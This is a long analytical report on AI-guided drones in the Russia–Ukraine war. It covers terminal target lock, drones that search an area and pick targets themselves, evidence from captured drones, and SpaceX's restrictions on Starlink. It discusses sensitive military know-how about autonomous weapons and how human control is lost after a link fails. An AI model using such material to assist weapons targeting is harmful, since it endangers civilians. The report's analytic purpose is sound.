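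Published lock ranges differ by a factor of five or more. A soldier who tried the TFL-1 told Le Monde that it could track a moving target from 400 metres. DroneXL (2026) gives up to 1,000 metres for the same module on a newer drone, against vehicles moving at up to 80 km/h. CSIS gives an average of 1 km in combat, rising to 2 km in ideal conditions. In the Reuters report *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Hunder, 2025), a pilot from the 58th Brigade with the call sign Mex says he can mark a car that is still 2 to 3 km away. But a Ukrainian manufacturer cited by the Institute for the Study of War said in May 2025 that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. Cameras have probably improved since then, but weather, target size and the quality of the video link must also explain some of the differences.

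The share of Ukrainian drones that can do this is unclear. According to CSIS, Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, out of nearly 2 million drones in total, or about 0.5%. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War still judged that neither side was using such drones at scale. Four months later the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* called AI "fairly standard issue" on FPV drones, largely in the form of last-mile targeting, another name for terminal guidance. Hunder reported in November that Ukraine had introduced dozens of systems, some of them on thousands of drones. Ukraine builds several million drones a year, so even several thousand drones for each of several dozen systems would be a small part of the total. By the end of 2025, most crews could probably get drones with terminal guidance, but most of the drones they flew probably still lacked it.

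### How often the drones hit

Defence Matters reports the companies' claim that the TFL-1 produces two to four times as many hits for about 10% more money, and adds that nobody has published independent test data. The other figures come from interviews and small numbers of launches. Ukrainska Pravda's *Machine "vision"* also gives an April 2024 estimate for unguided drones.

| Hit rate | Who gives the figure | Basis |
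|---|---|---|
| 10–15% unguided, 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | Front-line operators | Interviews by CSIS |
| About 20% unguided | Journalists at Ukrainska Pravda | Not stated |
| 10–20% unguided, 70–80% guided | Independent researchers at CSIS | Interviews with officials and makers |
| 20% before the module, 80% with it | The Fourth Law's founder, to the Kyiv Independent | Preliminary results from one brigade |
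| 10 hits in 10 guided launches | A military unit, relayed by RBC-Ukraine | First tests of the TFL-1 |
| About 10 successes in 20 guided launches | A pilot of the Nemesis brigade, relayed by RBC-Ukraine | First combat results |

None of these figures comes from the defence ministry. CSIS's figure and the founder's are close, but CSIS interviewed the founder for its study and may have relied partly on the same makers' results, so the agreement is weaker support than it seems.

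The Nemesis pilot's figure is the most useful one because it comes from a user in combat and is lower than the advertised figures. But twenty launches is a small sample. If half succeed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Even the low end is better than the 10 to 15% that ordinary operators report without guidance, but it's no better than what a highly skilled pilot already achieves. Guidance may therefore help most by letting average pilots do what the best ones can. CSIS found that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day, which matters to an outnumbered army.

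A drone can also count as a success in these figures even if the tank it hits can still drive away. Operators told CSIS that guided drones strike within a "reasonable" radius, so they are likely to hit a tank somewhere, but not necessarily where its armour is weak.

### From FPV drones to larger drones and interceptors

*Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that short-range FPV drones got AI guidance on a large scale in 2025, and that fixed-wing drones that attack supply routes followed in 2026. Ukraine builds millions of the FPV drones each year and tens of thousands of the fixed-wing ones. Ukraine said that in an earlier long-range attack, Operation Spiderweb against Russian air bases in June 2025, some drones continued toward their targets after losing contact with their operators.

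The Hornet, made by Perennial Autonomy, is the best-known of the fixed-wing drones. Rozouvan (2026) reports in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* that a defence source told Janes Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months and that they can fly more than 200 km. The operator stays connected to the drone through its Starlink satellite terminal. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* explains that a steep dive or sharp turn can make the antenna lose the satellites, so the drone uses target lock for the last stretch.

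In that case the drone loses its link because of the way it attacks, not because of jamming, and the crew can expect this before launch. The Hornet may also be able to choose its own targets, according to an analyst quoted in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*.

Ukraine has also put terminal guidance on interceptors, the drones it uses to shoot down Russian attack drones. *Defender Media shows video of how terminal guidance system works*, a report on the Ukrainian site Censor.NET, describes the LITAVR, which costs 83,000 hryvnias and has carried the system as standard since March 2026. The system can mark a target up to 2 km away, depending on the weather. The operator checks the target by eye and presses a button labelled "Intercept", and can still control the thrust or detonate the drone remotely afterwards. At its top speed of 300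 km/h, the LITAVR covers 2 km in 24 seconds. Its targets have nobody aboard, so the lost seconds matter less than in an attack on a road. The remaining danger is to people under the debris, or to a friendly aircraft that the operator has mistaken for a Russian drone.

One experiment separated the choice of target further from the strike. The Kyiv Independent describes a test in western Ukraine in which a reconnaissance drone photographed a parked civilian car from every angle and sent the pictures to a cheap attack drone, the D4, which used its own camera to find the matching car. Light rain blurred the D4's lens and sent it off course for about 20 minutes before it corrected itself without the operators' help. The method could extend last-mile targeting to 100 km or more. A person would still have chosen the car, but more than 20 minutes could pass between that choice and the impact, and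 the software would have to find the car before following it, much as it does when it reacquires a lost target.

### How a lock fails

Simple trackers follow a patch of the picture. When a vehicle drives into shadow or along a line of trees, the patch changes and the tracker may lose the vehicle. The Fourth Law says that its neural network recognises the vehicle itself and can keep tracking it through such changes. Smoke is harder for either method because it may hide the vehicle completely for a while.

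A tracker can also switch to another object. In combat footage from January 2024, which the Institute for the Study of War discusses, a Russian Lancet locked onto an armoured vehicle, then veered away at the last moment and struck a pile of debris. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade, told CEPA, a Washington think tank, that trees confuse the software and that it sometimes mistakes the glint of a puddle for a vehicle. His operators therefore double-check automatic locks, but they cannot see the tracker switch targets after they lose the video.

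Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told the Kyiv Independent that the software can distinguish a tank from a person, but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one or a soldier from a civilian. Much of the footage available for training it came from cheap analogue cameras. Software that recognises vehicles only by type also has little basis for distinguishing two trucks of the same type driving close together. Mex told Reuters that his system has a memory of motorcycles, cars and other objects, so if he places his mark from far away, it adjusts to the car. This corrects an imprecise mark, but in traffic it could presumably select the wrong car.

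Both armies also put out decoys such as inflatable tanks. CSIS says both that AI-powered software counters decoys that fool the eye and that decoys confuse operators and algorithms alike. Each claim is probably true at different times, as each side adapts. A drone that hits an inflatable tank in a field has mostly wasted its warhead, so this failure is a bigger problem for the army that launched it than for people living nearby.

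The pilot can choose the wrong target before the software takes over. If there is a jammer near the target, the pilot has to lock on from outside the jammer's range, when the vehicle is still small in the picture. Waiting would give a better view but increase the risk of losing the link. Hunder describes the target of Mex's 20 km strike as "what appeared to be a Russian tank", and a pilot looking at a distant shape through an analogue camera may often be no more certain than that. AURA AI helps by drawing rectangles around possible targets, including ones the pilot might have missed. The pilot still confirms the attack, but sometimes chooses from targets the software has proposed, and a pilot in a hurry may rely more on the software's suggestion than on what the picture shows.

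### Guided strikes and uncontrolled crashes

Supporters of terminal guidance can argue that drones without it are often worse, because a guided drone that loses its link still goes where a person meant it to go. Ukrainska Pravda reported in 2024 that an FPV drone without guidance falls or hovers aimlessly when a jammer blocks its signal, and DroneXL described the same behaviour two years later. An armed drone may then fall on whoever is below, or lie unexploded until somebody finds it.

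As a rough comparison, if 15% of unguided drones hit, a crew needs six to seven launches per hit, and more than five of those drones go astray. At 75%, the middle of the CSIS range for guided drones, one drone goes astray for every three hits. At the 50% that the Nemesis pilot reported, one goes astray for every hit. At either rate, guidance leaves far fewer armed drones lying around for the same number of destroyed vehicles. If the army uses the drones it saves to attack more vehicles, though, the number of strays will fall less, or not at all.

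The argument depends on where the drones fly. Over trenches and empty fields, a falling drone is unlikely to hurt a civilian, so the benefit of guidance is almost entirely military. Over towns and roads, falling drones are more dangerous, but it is also more likely that people will be near a guided drone's target. The comparison also leaves out a third option, which is for the drone to break off the attack and steer itself to open ground after losing the link. Software that can follow a moving truck could often do this too. Guidance is safer than an uncontrolled crash, but completing the attack may not be the safest use of it.

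The main objection to completing the attack is that the scene may have changed since the pilot chose the target. Somebody walking at an ordinary pace covers about 28 metres in 20 seconds and more than 100 metres in 80, enough to come out of a house and reach a parked truck. A car can arrive from much further away. The truck may also drive away, and a locked drone will follow it and explode in a village if the driver turns into one. Artillery doesn't have this drawback, because a shell can't be recalled either but lands at the place the gunner chose.

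Oleksii Hetman, a military analyst interviewed by UNN, describes the onboard AI as a computing system that compares camera images with stored examples and adjusts the flight accordingly, without understanding the situation as an operator does. A designer could program the software to abandon the attack whenever a person appears near the target, but because it cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers, Russian crews could then protect a vehicle by standing next to it.

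Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, told NPR that his drones are "sort of calculators" and no more likely to rebel than a warehouse full of shells. He is right about that, but the objection still applies if a drone keeps following its target accurately after the attack has become a bad idea. He also says that Russia uses the same technology, and that if Ukraine loses the war, it will have no chance to argue about the ethics of AI. This argument is harder to answer, because it gives a country under invasion a strong reason to accept some risk from guided drones, though it doesn't establish how much.

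That risk varies more with time and place than with the make of the module. When a pilot locks onto a tank on an empty road and loses contact for the last 12 seconds, there is little to reconsider and probably too little time to do it, because video can lag by two or three seconds. In a four-minute chase toward a town, there is more to reconsider and more time to do it, even apart from the legal duty to cancel some attacks. An army could limit how long a drone may continue after losing its link, with a shorter limit near houses. But manufacturers are working toward longer locks, because a pilot who can lock on from further away is less exposed to jamming, and a strict time limit would give up part of that advantage.

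## Drones that search an area and choose targets themselves

In June 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry described how its mid-range drones attack supply routes and air defences up to 200 km behind the Russian front. An operator flies the drone at first, and onboard systems take over navigation and targeting once it reaches a designated area on the map, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*. According to RBC-Ukraine's *AI drones behind severing of key Crimea supply routes, says Defense Ministry* (2026), the software then searches the video for the outlines of particular types of equipment. If the target is an air-defence position, the software recognises a launcher or radar, places a lock-on marker on it and steers the drone into a dive.

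Here the software places the marker that the pilot would place in a target lock. This comes close to the area search, mode 7 in the list of fallback modes.

### Who picks the target

Whether a person or the software chooses the target depends on what the planners knew at launch. If a reconnaissance drone had already photographed a launcher and they sent the attack drone to destroy it, a person chose the target and the software only has to find it again. If they knew only that Russian launchers operated somewhere in the grid, the software chooses one. *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (Konyk, 2026) reports that the drone locks on automatically when it identifies "the designated equipment or structure". This could describe either case, because a planner can designate one launcher or launchers in general. No version of the June account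 mentions a person approving the marker before the dive, or indicates whether the operator still has a picture by then.

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* says a human operator makes the final decision on target selection and engagement. LB.ua's *Ukrainian Defence Forces use more than 70 AI and computer vision systems* (2026) relayed that announcement on 18 August. But the ministry's *Middle-strike operations* says the FP-2, Hornet and Bulava drones scan the terrain and independently identify targets in the final kilometres of flight.

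The two statements are compatible while the operator link works, since the software can propose a target and a person can approve it. If the link fails before anyone has approved a target, the drone has to break off or attack without approval. If it attacks, the human's "final decision" was the decision to launch. Neither page explains which of these a Ukrainian drone does, so it remains open who picks the target in that case.

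Reports differ on whether the Hornet chooses its own targets. According to the German newspaper BILD, as cited in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Deploys Ex-Google CEO-Backed AI Hornet Drones Against Russian Logistics*, the software highlights and ranks objects, and an operator then approves the strike over Starlink. UNITED24 Media also reports that Ukraine's Azov corps, which flies Hornets, says the video is sharp enough for operators to tell military targets from civilian traffic. But Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes, told the BBC that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets toward a rough area more than 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto targets "as they find them" (quoted in Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). Euromaidan Press' *So many Ukrainian AI drones are hunting Russian trucks* (2026)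 goes further and claims that the onboard AI spots targets and steers to a strike "all by itself".

A source close to the Hornet's manufacturer, discussing a smaller drone called the Bumblebee, told Janes (2026) that the company does not support fully autonomous target selection or engagement. The Bumblebee's operator chooses from targets the AI has identified. For the Hornet, Janes lists autonomous "detection, tracking, and engagement" but not selection, which is the step in dispute. Rozouvan repeats Janes's description.

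The most likely explanation is that some of these drones can work either way. The ministry says the models it trains on battlefield images can be used both to steer a drone after an operator marks a target and to detect targets independently in a defined area "according to set mission logic", as Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames* reports.

Even when an operator approves the target, they may have little time to look at it. The Hornet's cameras acquire targets from an average of 300 to 500 metres, according to Militarnyi's *American Hornet*. The Russian outlet RIAMO gives the drone's cruising speed as 100 to 120 km/h in *Hornet*. At that speed, it covers the distance in 9 to 18 seconds. A crew that wants more time to look has to make the drone circle.

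### What captured Russian drones show

The evidence on Russian drones comes mostly from captured examples. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence published details of the V2U, an attack drone that Russia was using on the Sumy front. Its technicians found a camera, a storage drive, a single satellite-navigation receiver and a Chinese minicomputer built around Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small processor module suited to running neural networks. They inferred from the single receiver, which would be easy to jam, that the drone could navigate using images. They also concluded that it could search for and select targets on its own.

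Around the same time, Ukrainian officials described a version of the Shahed (the Iranian design that Russia builds as the Geran) that had an infrared camera and the same type of Nvidia processor. It reportedly also carried a radio modem, so an operator could have been choosing targets by video while the processor only tracked them.

A drone's parts show the most it could do. A camera and a fast processor are enough for an area search, but a drone also needs them for image navigation or for following a target that a person has marked. Investigators need the software to find out which of these the drone did, and they may not get it. CSIS reports that Ukrainian developers encrypt their onboard software to keep others from reading it. Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics* reports that Russian engineers took apart a captured Hornet without obtaining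 the software that makes it work.

In autumn 2025 the radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov examined a newly intercepted Russian drone that neither sent nor received signals, and told the BBC that it could find and attack targets by itself. The BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* doesn't name the model. If the drone had no radio, nobody approved its target during the flight. It could still have been looking for a particular building from a stored photograph, in which case a person chose the target before launch. The drone therefore doesn't prove that software selected targets, but it does show that Russia was willing to launch an attack drone that nobody could recall after launch.

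Beskrestnov called the technology a future threat, which suggests it was still rare. The Institute for the Study of War notes that Ukrainian officials had already seen Russia use more drones with AI functions in May 2025, but it does not specify the type. Neither report shows how often Russian drones have chosen targets without a person's involvement.

### What a person approves before a search

Before a search, the crew approves a type of target, an area and a time period. The drone picks the specific target later, possibly long after losing contact with the crew, so nobody has checked whether the target is a military vehicle or who is standing next to it.

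The crew can judge the area beforehand. Danylo Tsvyok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, gives an example in LB.ua's *The question is not how to achieve 100% autonomy* (2026). If the enemy is advancing from a known direction and there are certainly no friendly troops there, an automatic gun turret can fire by itself. If civilians may be present, he says, the challenge is managing the risk, and his centre currently leaves the final decision to a person. In *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026), Amir describes a Swedish test that followed the same principle. The drone picked and struck its own target, but people had drawn the map that set its limits.

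Soldiers can watch the ground in front of a fixed turret, but a drone's crew knows a search area 150 km away from maps and earlier reconnaissance. If nobody sets a time limit, the drone can search until its battery runs out. A Hornet with a range of 200 km that has flown 150 km to its search area has about 50 km left, enough to search for 25 to 30 minutes at cruising speed. In that time, a bus can arrive after a convoy has left the road.

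Software that recognises shapes also misses things a pilot would notice. A Ukrainian operator of the HX-2, a German attack drone that proposes targets for the pilot to confirm, told DW that the system can't detect whether a target has already been destroyed. The pilot can reject such a target, but a drone searching alone might attack a burnt-out truck while people are recovering bodies from it.

### An invented example with 55 vehicles

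Suppose, using invented numbers, that an area holds 5 military trucks and 50 civilian vehicles. The drone's software recognises 90% of the military trucks and mistakes 5% of the civilian vehicles for military ones. On average it flags 4.5 military trucks and 2.5 civilian vehicles. Civilian vehicles therefore make up 36% of those it flags, even though it mistakes only 5% of them for military ones. If the drone meets the vehicles in random order and attacks the first one it flags, it hits a civilian vehicle about a third of the time.

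The crew can improve the odds by choosing a different area, or the developers can raise the threshold, which is how closely an object must match before the software flags it. In the table, a higher threshold lowers recognition to 70% and mistakes to 1%.

| Situation | Military flagged | Civilian flagged | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original area: 5 military, 50 civilian | 4.5 | 2.5 | 36% |
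| A quarter of the area, same mix of traffic | 1.1 | 0.6 | 36% |
| Road to a depot: 4 military, 5 civilian | 3.6 | 0.25 | 6% |
| Original area, stricter threshold | 3.5 | 0.5 | 13% |
| Road to a depot, stricter threshold | 2.8 | 0.05 | 2% |
| Original area after 4 military trucks have left | 0.9 | 2.5 | 74% |

A smaller area doesn't lower the civilian share unless it also has a higher ratio of target trucks to civilian vehicles. A stricter threshold helps everywhere, but it makes the drone miss more of the target trucks. The last row is the most worrying because the crew cannot see the trucks leave. If all five leave, every vehicle the drone flags is civilian, and it has a 92% chance of flagging at least one of the 50, assuming its mistakes are independent.

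The software's identification mistakes probably aren't independent. The Hornet footage that UNITED24 Media describes shows attacks on Kamaz and Ural trucks, which civilian firms also drive. Software that identifies vehicles by outline might nearly always mistake a builder's Kamaz for an army truck, but never a small hatchback. Russian forces also move supplies in ordinary vans, so developers cannot exclude every vehicle that looks civilian without giving up many real targets.

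The ministry says its neural networks separate real equipment from decoys by shape, texture and engine heat. This helps against inflatable launchers, but civilian vans also have warm engines. According to Militarnyi, the Hornet normally carries two daylight cameras, and Russian reports of an experimental thermal camera appeared only in 2026, so many Hornets presumably cannot detect heat.

Russian crews have started painting zebra stripes on vehicles to confuse the software, which could make matters worse for civilians. If the paint halved the recognition rate for military trucks in the original area to 45%, the software would flag an average of 2.25 military trucks and still flag 2.5 civilian vehicles, so more than half of its targets would be civilian.

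Real figures exist only for the first half of the calculation. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says Avengers, its system for analysing video from the front, detects 70% of the enemy equipment that appears in it, but gives no rate of false alarms. In September 2026 the ministry and Brave1, the state defence-technology cluster, tested guidance modules from seven companies, according to the ministry's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. Each drone had to fly 2 km, acquire a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six companies passed by hitting it in at least two of three attempts. The published scenario includes no civilian vehicles, so a module that couldn't distinguish them from military ones could have passed.

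The civilian share depends heavily on the type of target. Launchers and radars, the ministry's example, look unlike anything civilians drive, so the software rarely mistakes civilian vehicles for them. Trucks are harder because civilians drive them too, and Euromaidan Press reports that many Hornets appear to search for trucks.

### The military argument

A searching drone is useful to an army facing heavy jamming because the enemy can't stop it by cutting the link. A drone with only target lock needs the link until the pilot has marked a target, whereas a searching drone can lose contact long before it finds one. Russia then has to shoot it down, hide from it or cover the roads with nets. *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* reports an Azov officer telling TWZ that Russia concentrates its defences in the first 50 km behind the front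 and cannot protect everything to a depth of 300 km.

A unit's deputy commander, call sign Chicago, says in NV's *Hornet vs Zebra* that the unit now achieves as many successful strikes in a day as it used to in a week, partly because of the Hornet. NV withholds the numbers for security reasons. The ministry says Ukraine quadrupled its destruction of equipment and supply routes at these distances over a few months. *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, counts 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026, the month Russia had its first net loss of territory in years.

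These results support buying more AI-guided drones, but they are weak evidence for letting software choose the targets. The drones also had longer range, a satellite link and terminal guidance, any of which could explain the improvement. RSIS calls the drones semi-autonomous. To show that software should choose the targets, the army would have to compare searching drones with otherwise identical ones whose operators approve each target, and count mistaken strikes as well as hits.

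### How many drones really attack alone

Many researchers doubt that drones often choose targets themselves. CSIS found that Ukrainian systems typically did not find, select and engage targets without a person, and that true autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield. But its data end in 2024, before the Hornet campaign. In autumn 2025 Yuriy Myronenko, a deputy defence minister, told the BBC that a drone able to find a target, attack it, assess the damage and fly home did not exist yet, though Ukraine had "partly implemented it in some devices". His description includes more than choosing a target, since a one-way drone can do that without assessing damage or flying home.

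Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's digital minister and later its defence minister, claimed that a carrier drone could deliver two FPV drones up to 300 km away, which would then find and attack targets autonomously. Babel's *Ukrainian defense forces use AI-based parent drone in combat* reports his statement, in which he also promoted a state-backed product and gave no count of attacks.

Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Russian drone designer Dmitry Kuzyakin denied that the Hornet has "smart AI" and said it uses preset algorithms to navigate and recognise objects. He may be right, but this has little bearing on whether a person or the drone picks the target. The Harpy used preset rules to search for radars in the 1980s. A simple recognition program can select a truck without anyone's approval if its designers connect it to the steering.

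Published footage can't settle the question either. Ukraine was using about 110 Hornets a day in the summer of 2026, and army units decide which recordings to release. A unit has good reason to show an operator carefully approving a strike on a fuel truck. If a drone lost its link and then chose a target, the crew may have no recording of the attack.

It is fairly safe to say that some drones in this war can search an area and attack what they find, and that people approved the targets in many of the strikes for which details exist. The share of attacks in which software chose the target could be tiny or substantial.

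### A fallback or the normal setting

In the ministry's June account, the software takes over when the drone reaches the grid, whether or not the link has failed. According to RBC-Ukraine, jamming is often strongest near fixed targets, so planners expect to lose contact there and hand over control in advance. The search is then the planned last stage of the flight, so "fallback" is the wrong word for it. The word fits Beskrestnov's drone even less, since that drone had no link.

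RIAMO, citing the Russian aviation site Avia.pro, reports that a Hornet that loses contact completely turns toward its target's last known position and starts searching on its own. This is plausible, but Avia.pro doesn't show how it learned what the software does, and Russian outlets have an interest in portraying Ukrainian drones as uncontrolled.

How often machines choose targets depends partly on what starts the search. Eisenhower's commanders could retaliate with nuclear weapons on their own authority only if they could not reach the president, so they could not use that authority while communications worked. A drone that searches for targets only after losing its operator link has a similar limit. If a drone starts searching whenever it reaches its search area, better communications don't reduce the number of attacks in which software picks the target.

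Letting drones choose targets themselves can also save operators' time, even when there is no jamming. If a brigade sends 100 drones to search for half an hour each, having an operator watch each one takes 50 hours of work in total, and Ukraine is short of soldiers. Yaroslav Azhnyuk of The Fourth Law told the BBC that a soldier will eventually press a button in a smartphone app and the drone will do the rest. The ministry wants every drone at the front to have computer vision and AI functions. RBC-Ukraine reports that, according to Brave1, military units will decide which missions use automatic guidance. Brave1 doesn't make jamming a condition.

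Once the software can recognise and track targets, turning on automatic attack can be a small change. The Ukrainian company DevDroid makes remotely controlled machine guns that detect and track people, but it has left out automatic firing because the software might mistake a Ukrainian soldier for a Russian one. A company representative told the BBC that "we can enable it" once there is enough experience to know when it is safe.

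Crews also have a reason to stay in control while they can. A person looking at good video can reject a wreck or a school bus that the software has flagged, and a wasted Hornet costs thousands of dollars. The Hornet sends that video through Starlink, so whether a person approves the target depends partly on a connection that the Ukrainian army does not own.

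## Starlink and the power of a private company to cut the link

Starlink is a commercial internet service that Elon Musk's SpaceX provides through satellites in low orbit. Musk switched it on over Ukraine in the first days of Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, and Ukraine has since received more than 50,000 terminals, according to Euronews' *SpaceX и Минобороны Украины блокируют доступ России к Starlink* (2026). Soldiers use them for ordinary communications and for flying drones. The signal is hard for an enemy to jam, but SpaceX can cut it off remotely. The company has limited military use of the service several times since 2022, and in most cases people still dispute who decided on the limit or what changed.

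### The drone boats off Crimea, September 2022

On the night of 16–17 September 2022, Ukraine sent explosive drone boats against Russian warships in the bay of Sevastopol for the first time, but the boats lost the link to their operators on the way. Operators steer such boats and classify targets by video through a Starlink antenna, as a researcher at the London think tank RUSI explained in its *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Ukraine* (2025).

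Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had secretly told his engineers to turn off coverage within 100 km of the Crimean coast. Musk replied on X that SpaceX "did not deactivate anything" because those regions had never been active, according to TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Retracts Account of Starlink Crimean Blackout*. On 8 September 2023 Isaacson corrected himself in a post quoted by Snopes (2023). He wrote that the Ukrainians had mistakenly thought coverage reached Crimea, and that Musk had refused their request to enable it because he thought, "probably correctly", that the attack would cause a major war. A day later Isaacson added that Musk now said the policy of not enabling coverage there predated the request and that he had only reaffirmed it that night, according to Space4Peace's *Elon Musk biographer admits suggestion SpaceX head blocked Ukraine drone attack*.

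The Washington Post, which had printed an extract from the book, worded its correction differently. As quoted by The Daily Wire, the Post said Musk "had already disabled" coverage near the coast before the attack began. Disabling coverage is different from never activating it, so the corrections leave open whether the area once had service.

Euromaidan Press' *UP: Elon Musk indeed thwarted Ukrainian attack on Crimea by blocking Starlink* reports that Ukrainians who took part told Ukrainska Pravda the connection stopped abruptly 70 km from the target. The abrupt loss fits Musk's account, because a boat loses its link just as suddenly when it crosses an existing coverage boundary as when somebody switches off its coverage. The distance doesn't fit, because Sevastopol lies on the coast, so a boat 70 km away would already have been at least 30 km inside a zone that began 100 km from the coast.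 Either one of the figures is rough or the boats still had service inside the zone.

Both sides agree that Ukraine asked for coverage and Musk refused. He said that granting the request would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war".

### The Kherson offensive, autumn 2022

Reuters reported a more serious case in July 2025. Deccan Herald's copy of the report, *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory* (2025), says that Musk told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson in late September 2022, while Ukraine was retaking territory in the south. Engineers deactivated at least a hundred terminals, which disrupted a plan to encircle Russian troops in the town of Beryslav, according to Liza Brovko's summary of the report for the Ukrainian outlet Babel. Semafor's *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine's Starlink access during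 2022 counteroffensive* (2025) adds that surveillance drones went dark and long-range artillery units lost a connection they used for aiming.

Reuters based its account of the order on three unnamed people who knew of it. SpaceX told Reuters that its reporting was inaccurate but did not say which part. Russian forces left the city of Kherson that November, so any cut delayed the Ukrainian advance without stopping it. If Reuters is right, units that had a working link lost it during an offensive. Crews can plan around a known coverage boundary but not around an order they haven't been told about.

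### Blocking Russian drones, early 2026

Starlink has never officially been on sale in Russia. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), Russian troops used terminals that came through third countries and were registered by front men, at first for internet access at the front and to relay drone video. By the end of 2025 they were attaching antennas to attack drones that could hit targets 80 km behind the lines, which let operators steer past Ukrainian jammers in real time. On 27 January 2026 drones hit a passenger train in the Kharkiv region. Serhii Beskrestnov, the radio specialist, who by then advised the defence ministry, said the attackers had controlled the drones through Starlink.

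Ukraine asked SpaceX for help. DroneXL (2026) reports that a speed limit took effect on 31 January and that enforcement of a "whitelist", a register of approved terminals, began on 5 February. Neither the Ukrainian government nor SpaceX published the details of the first measures. According to The Record, the Ukrainian military outlet ArmyInform put the speed limit at about 75 km/h, which is slower than attack drones normally fly.

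The register is better documented. *Countering russian drones*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, states that the Cabinet of Ministers adopted the register by resolution and that the ministry runs it with SpaceX. Civilians register their terminals at a public service centre, and military units use a separate, secure channel. Eurocom's *Блокада на Starlink за Русия* (2026) explains that switching off coverage by area would not have worked near the front, because Ukrainian and Russian units operate too close together there.

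Beskrestnov called the effect on Russian forces a "catastrophe" and said that some of their ground assaults had failed for lack of communications. He had an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because the register disconnected ordinary Russian units along with the drones. Some Ukrainians also lost service, and Beskrestnov apologised to them in UNN's *SpaceX began blocking Starlink for Russian drones*. Many soldiers had never reported terminals they had bought themselves or received from volunteers, because they feared a commander would take the terminals.

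### The speed limits of October and November 2026

Ukrainian forces got an exemption from the speed limit through special accounts with Starshield, SpaceX's version of the service for governments and armed forces. On the night of 13–14 October 2026, terminals with these accounts began to lose their connection at speeds from 72 to 161 km/h, depending on the unit, according to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026). The lowest figures are close to the limit ArmyInform reported in February, which suggests somebody had withdrawn the exemption. Kirill Lyukov, who runs the drone department of a Ukrainian military charity, told Militarnyi that he couldn't rule out a software fault.

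Nobody had warned the army, and several units cancelled missions, according to Hindustan Times' *Musk says Trump in charge after Ukraine blames SpaceX's Starshield*. By 15 October, terminals worked again at speeds of up to about 160 km/h. Full service returned on 24 October, when the defence ministry measured stable connections above 400 km/h. On 12 November, President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that a 161 km/h cap was back, The Kyiv Independent's *Starshield speed restrictions return, hampering efforts to intercept Russian drones, Zelensky says* reports. SpaceX denied changing anything, according to Outlook India's *Starshield Row Returns*.

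People who should know have given incompatible accounts of the October restriction.

- On 14 October Musk wrote that the US government owns and controls Starshield, and that the military and ultimately the president decide on any limits.
- Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). A senior US official replied that the president had never made such a request, which does not exclude a request by somebody else.
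- Sources of the Wall Street Journal said that Musk ordered the restriction himself. They disagreed on whether he had discussed it with Trump beforehand, as UNN's *Musk himself ordered Starshield's operations for Ukraine to be restricted* relays. CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* also attributes the decision to him.
- Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the Pentagon had given no instruction. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the president does not run SpaceX and cannot tell it what to do, according to 24ur's *Za upočasnitvijo Starshielda naj bi stal Elon Musk*.
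- On 24 October Musk wrote that Ukraine had broken the terms of ordinary Starlink by using it for "offensive drone strikes to kill people", and that this "loophole" had been closed the week before. He did not say who had closed it, as KJZZ's *Musk says SpaceX did restrict Starlink* (2026) points out.

Musk's two statements would be consistent if SpaceX had restricted only ordinary Starlink accounts, but the units that Militarnyi describes lost service on Starshield accounts. Beskrestnov rejected the charge of misuse and pointed out that ordinary Starlink has a speed limit of 70 to 90 km/h. On 21 November it was still unclear who was responsible.

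The contracts make it harder to find out who is responsible for cutting the link, because each party can plausibly say another is. Ukraine uses the Starlink accounts, and Germany is reportedly paying for them until April 2027. The Pentagon is the main customer for Starshield, and SpaceX runs the satellites.

### How a provider controls use

A satellite internet provider has to know where a terminal is to aim a beam at it, and can calculate the terminal's speed from successive positions. The provider can therefore sort users by location and speed without looking at what they send.

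| Means of control | What the provider relies on | What it cannot distinguish | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage by area | The terminal's position | Two armies in the same area | Crimea and reportedly Kherson in 2022, Russia throughout |
| Approval of terminals | A register | The registered owner and somebody who has captured the terminal | February 2026 |
| Speed limit | The terminal's movement | An attack drone and an interceptor | February, October and November 2026 |
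| Contract terms | Whatever the provider learns about the use | Depends on what it learns | Musk's statements of October 2026 |

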